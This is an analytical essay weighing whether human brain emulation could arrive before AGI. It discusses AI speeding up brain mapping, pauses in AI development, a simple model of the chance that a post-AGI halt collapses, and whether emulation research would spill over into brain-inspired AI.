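According to the memo, there is "essentially no overlap" between the timelines for emulation and AGI. This is too strong, because the institute's medians fall at about the same time as Schons's date for a human emulation. Someone who took both at face value would expect emulation and AGI to arrive close together.

However, the dates aren't equally firm. Under the institute's forecasts, AGI is about as likely to arrive before the median dates as after them, provided it arrives this century. Schons's date is optimistic and assumes that earlier projects succeed. His first emulation would also be a generic brain, and if it could not learn, it would fail the institute's test for AGI. The institute suggested in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that the median expert was substantially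 underestimating AI progress.

### If AI speeds up emulation

The best reason to doubt that conventional AI will come first is that AI could greatly speed up the development of brain emulation. Tracing neurons used to be the largest expense in brain mapping, and PATHFINDER has already reduced it. AI might also learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, which would partly make up for the lack of recordings that nobody can yet take in a large brain. A forecast based on the field's past progress would miss these gains.

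Schons expects extraordinary acceleration from AI in some places, but he doubts that the gains will multiply through dozens of interdependent steps. For example, if a project needs 12 years of laboratory work and 8 years of analysis, making the analysis ten times faster shortens the project from 20 years to 12.8.

AI research has fewer physical steps than brain emulation because researchers can run most of their experiments on computers. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its own model, Claude, wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Writing code is only part of research, but a brain-mapping laboratory cannot hand its tissue work to AI in this way. AI that falls short of AGI will therefore probably speed up AI research more than emulation. AGI might complete an emulation within a year or two, but conventional AI would already have come first.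 AI could reverse this order only if it were extremely useful to neuroscientists but much less useful to AI developers.

### If AI slows down

A long pause in AI development could give emulation time to catch up. AI companies have begun to discuss slowing down, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination on the pace of progress. But the pauses so far have been short. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. By Schons's dates, a pause would have to last two decades or more for emulation to catch up, and it might deprive neuroscientists of some of the AI tools they were counting on.

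The memo's writer considers a more favourable case, in which governments halt further AI development once AGI exists and researchers use the available AI to build emulations in 12 months. The writer guesses that spending $100 million on emulation beforehand would save about 0.3 months. This would matter only if the halt collapsed during the short period saved. The probability of that is roughly:

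V ≈ h × Δ × e^(−hT)

Here h is the chance of collapse each month, T is the 12 months that emulation takes, and Δ is the 0.3 months saved. The last factor is the chance that the halt survives for T months, and h × Δ is the chance that it collapses in the next Δ months. V is small if the halt is very stable, because the emulations will be finished in time anyway. It is also small if the halt is very fragile, because it will collapse long before they are ready. The largest value comes when h is 1/T:

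V = Δ / (e × T) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9 percent

So even with the most favourable rate of collapse, the early spending has less than a 1 percent chance of getting emulations finished before AI development resumes. That chance is proportional to the time early research is estimated to save, so raising the estimate from 0.3 months to six would raise the chance to about 18 percent.

### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

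Spending more on brain emulation could also speed up the development of AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom warned that work towards whole brain emulation might produce neuromorphic AI before it produced a faithful copy. He used "neuromorphic" to mean that the AI's design borrows from the brain, not that it runs on a particular type of chip. A copy needs nearly all of the brain's important mechanisms to work together, whereas an AI developer can use just one, such as a learning rule, and engineer the rest conventionally. Researchers will probably discover the mechanisms one at a time, so developers will be able to use some of them well before anyone can finish a copy.

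*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops this argument and adds that emulation researchers will be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning. Each gap they fill this way may bring them closer to a working system, but it also makes the system less like a human, so the fastest approach could produce brain-inspired AI instead of a copy.

Past advances in AI offer limited support for the worry. The memo's appendix lists major advances in deep learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience on only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. Neuroscience did not influence backpropagation or the transformer, the design behind current language models. The memo assumes that neuroscience contributes 3 percent of AI progress and that a $100 million emulation project would make up 7 percent of a year's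 relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives about 0.2 percent of a year, so the project would bring AGI forward by less than a day for each year AGI is away.

The essay replies that little has transferred from neuroscience to AI so far because neuroscience is still at an early stage. Both claims can be true, because a project close to a working copy of a human brain might help AI a great deal even if a small project in an immature field would do little.

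Functionalisation research is more likely than scanning to produce discoveries that help builders of brain-like AI. A scan mainly records how one brain is connected, while functionalisation would reveal how synapses change with experience, which is the learning rule these builders lack. One commenter on the essay mostly agrees with its argument but considers whole-brain mapping beneficial. Mapping might help AI developers by showing how the brain is organised, but it would not give them the learning rule. An emulation that can learn would need that rule, so its builders could hardly avoid the research most useful to developers of brain-like AI.

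*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* explores the hope that human copies would be safer than conventional AI. People who believe this have a reason to want emulation first, but their preference affects the order only if AI developers agree to wait. The memo's writer doubts that they should, because small chemical changes can alter a person's character and because engineers can inspect and test a language model more thoroughly than a copied brain.

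Spillover also matters less the faster conventional AI advances. If developers reach AGI with their present methods, they won't need the brain's learning rule, and emulation research will have had little effect on the timing.
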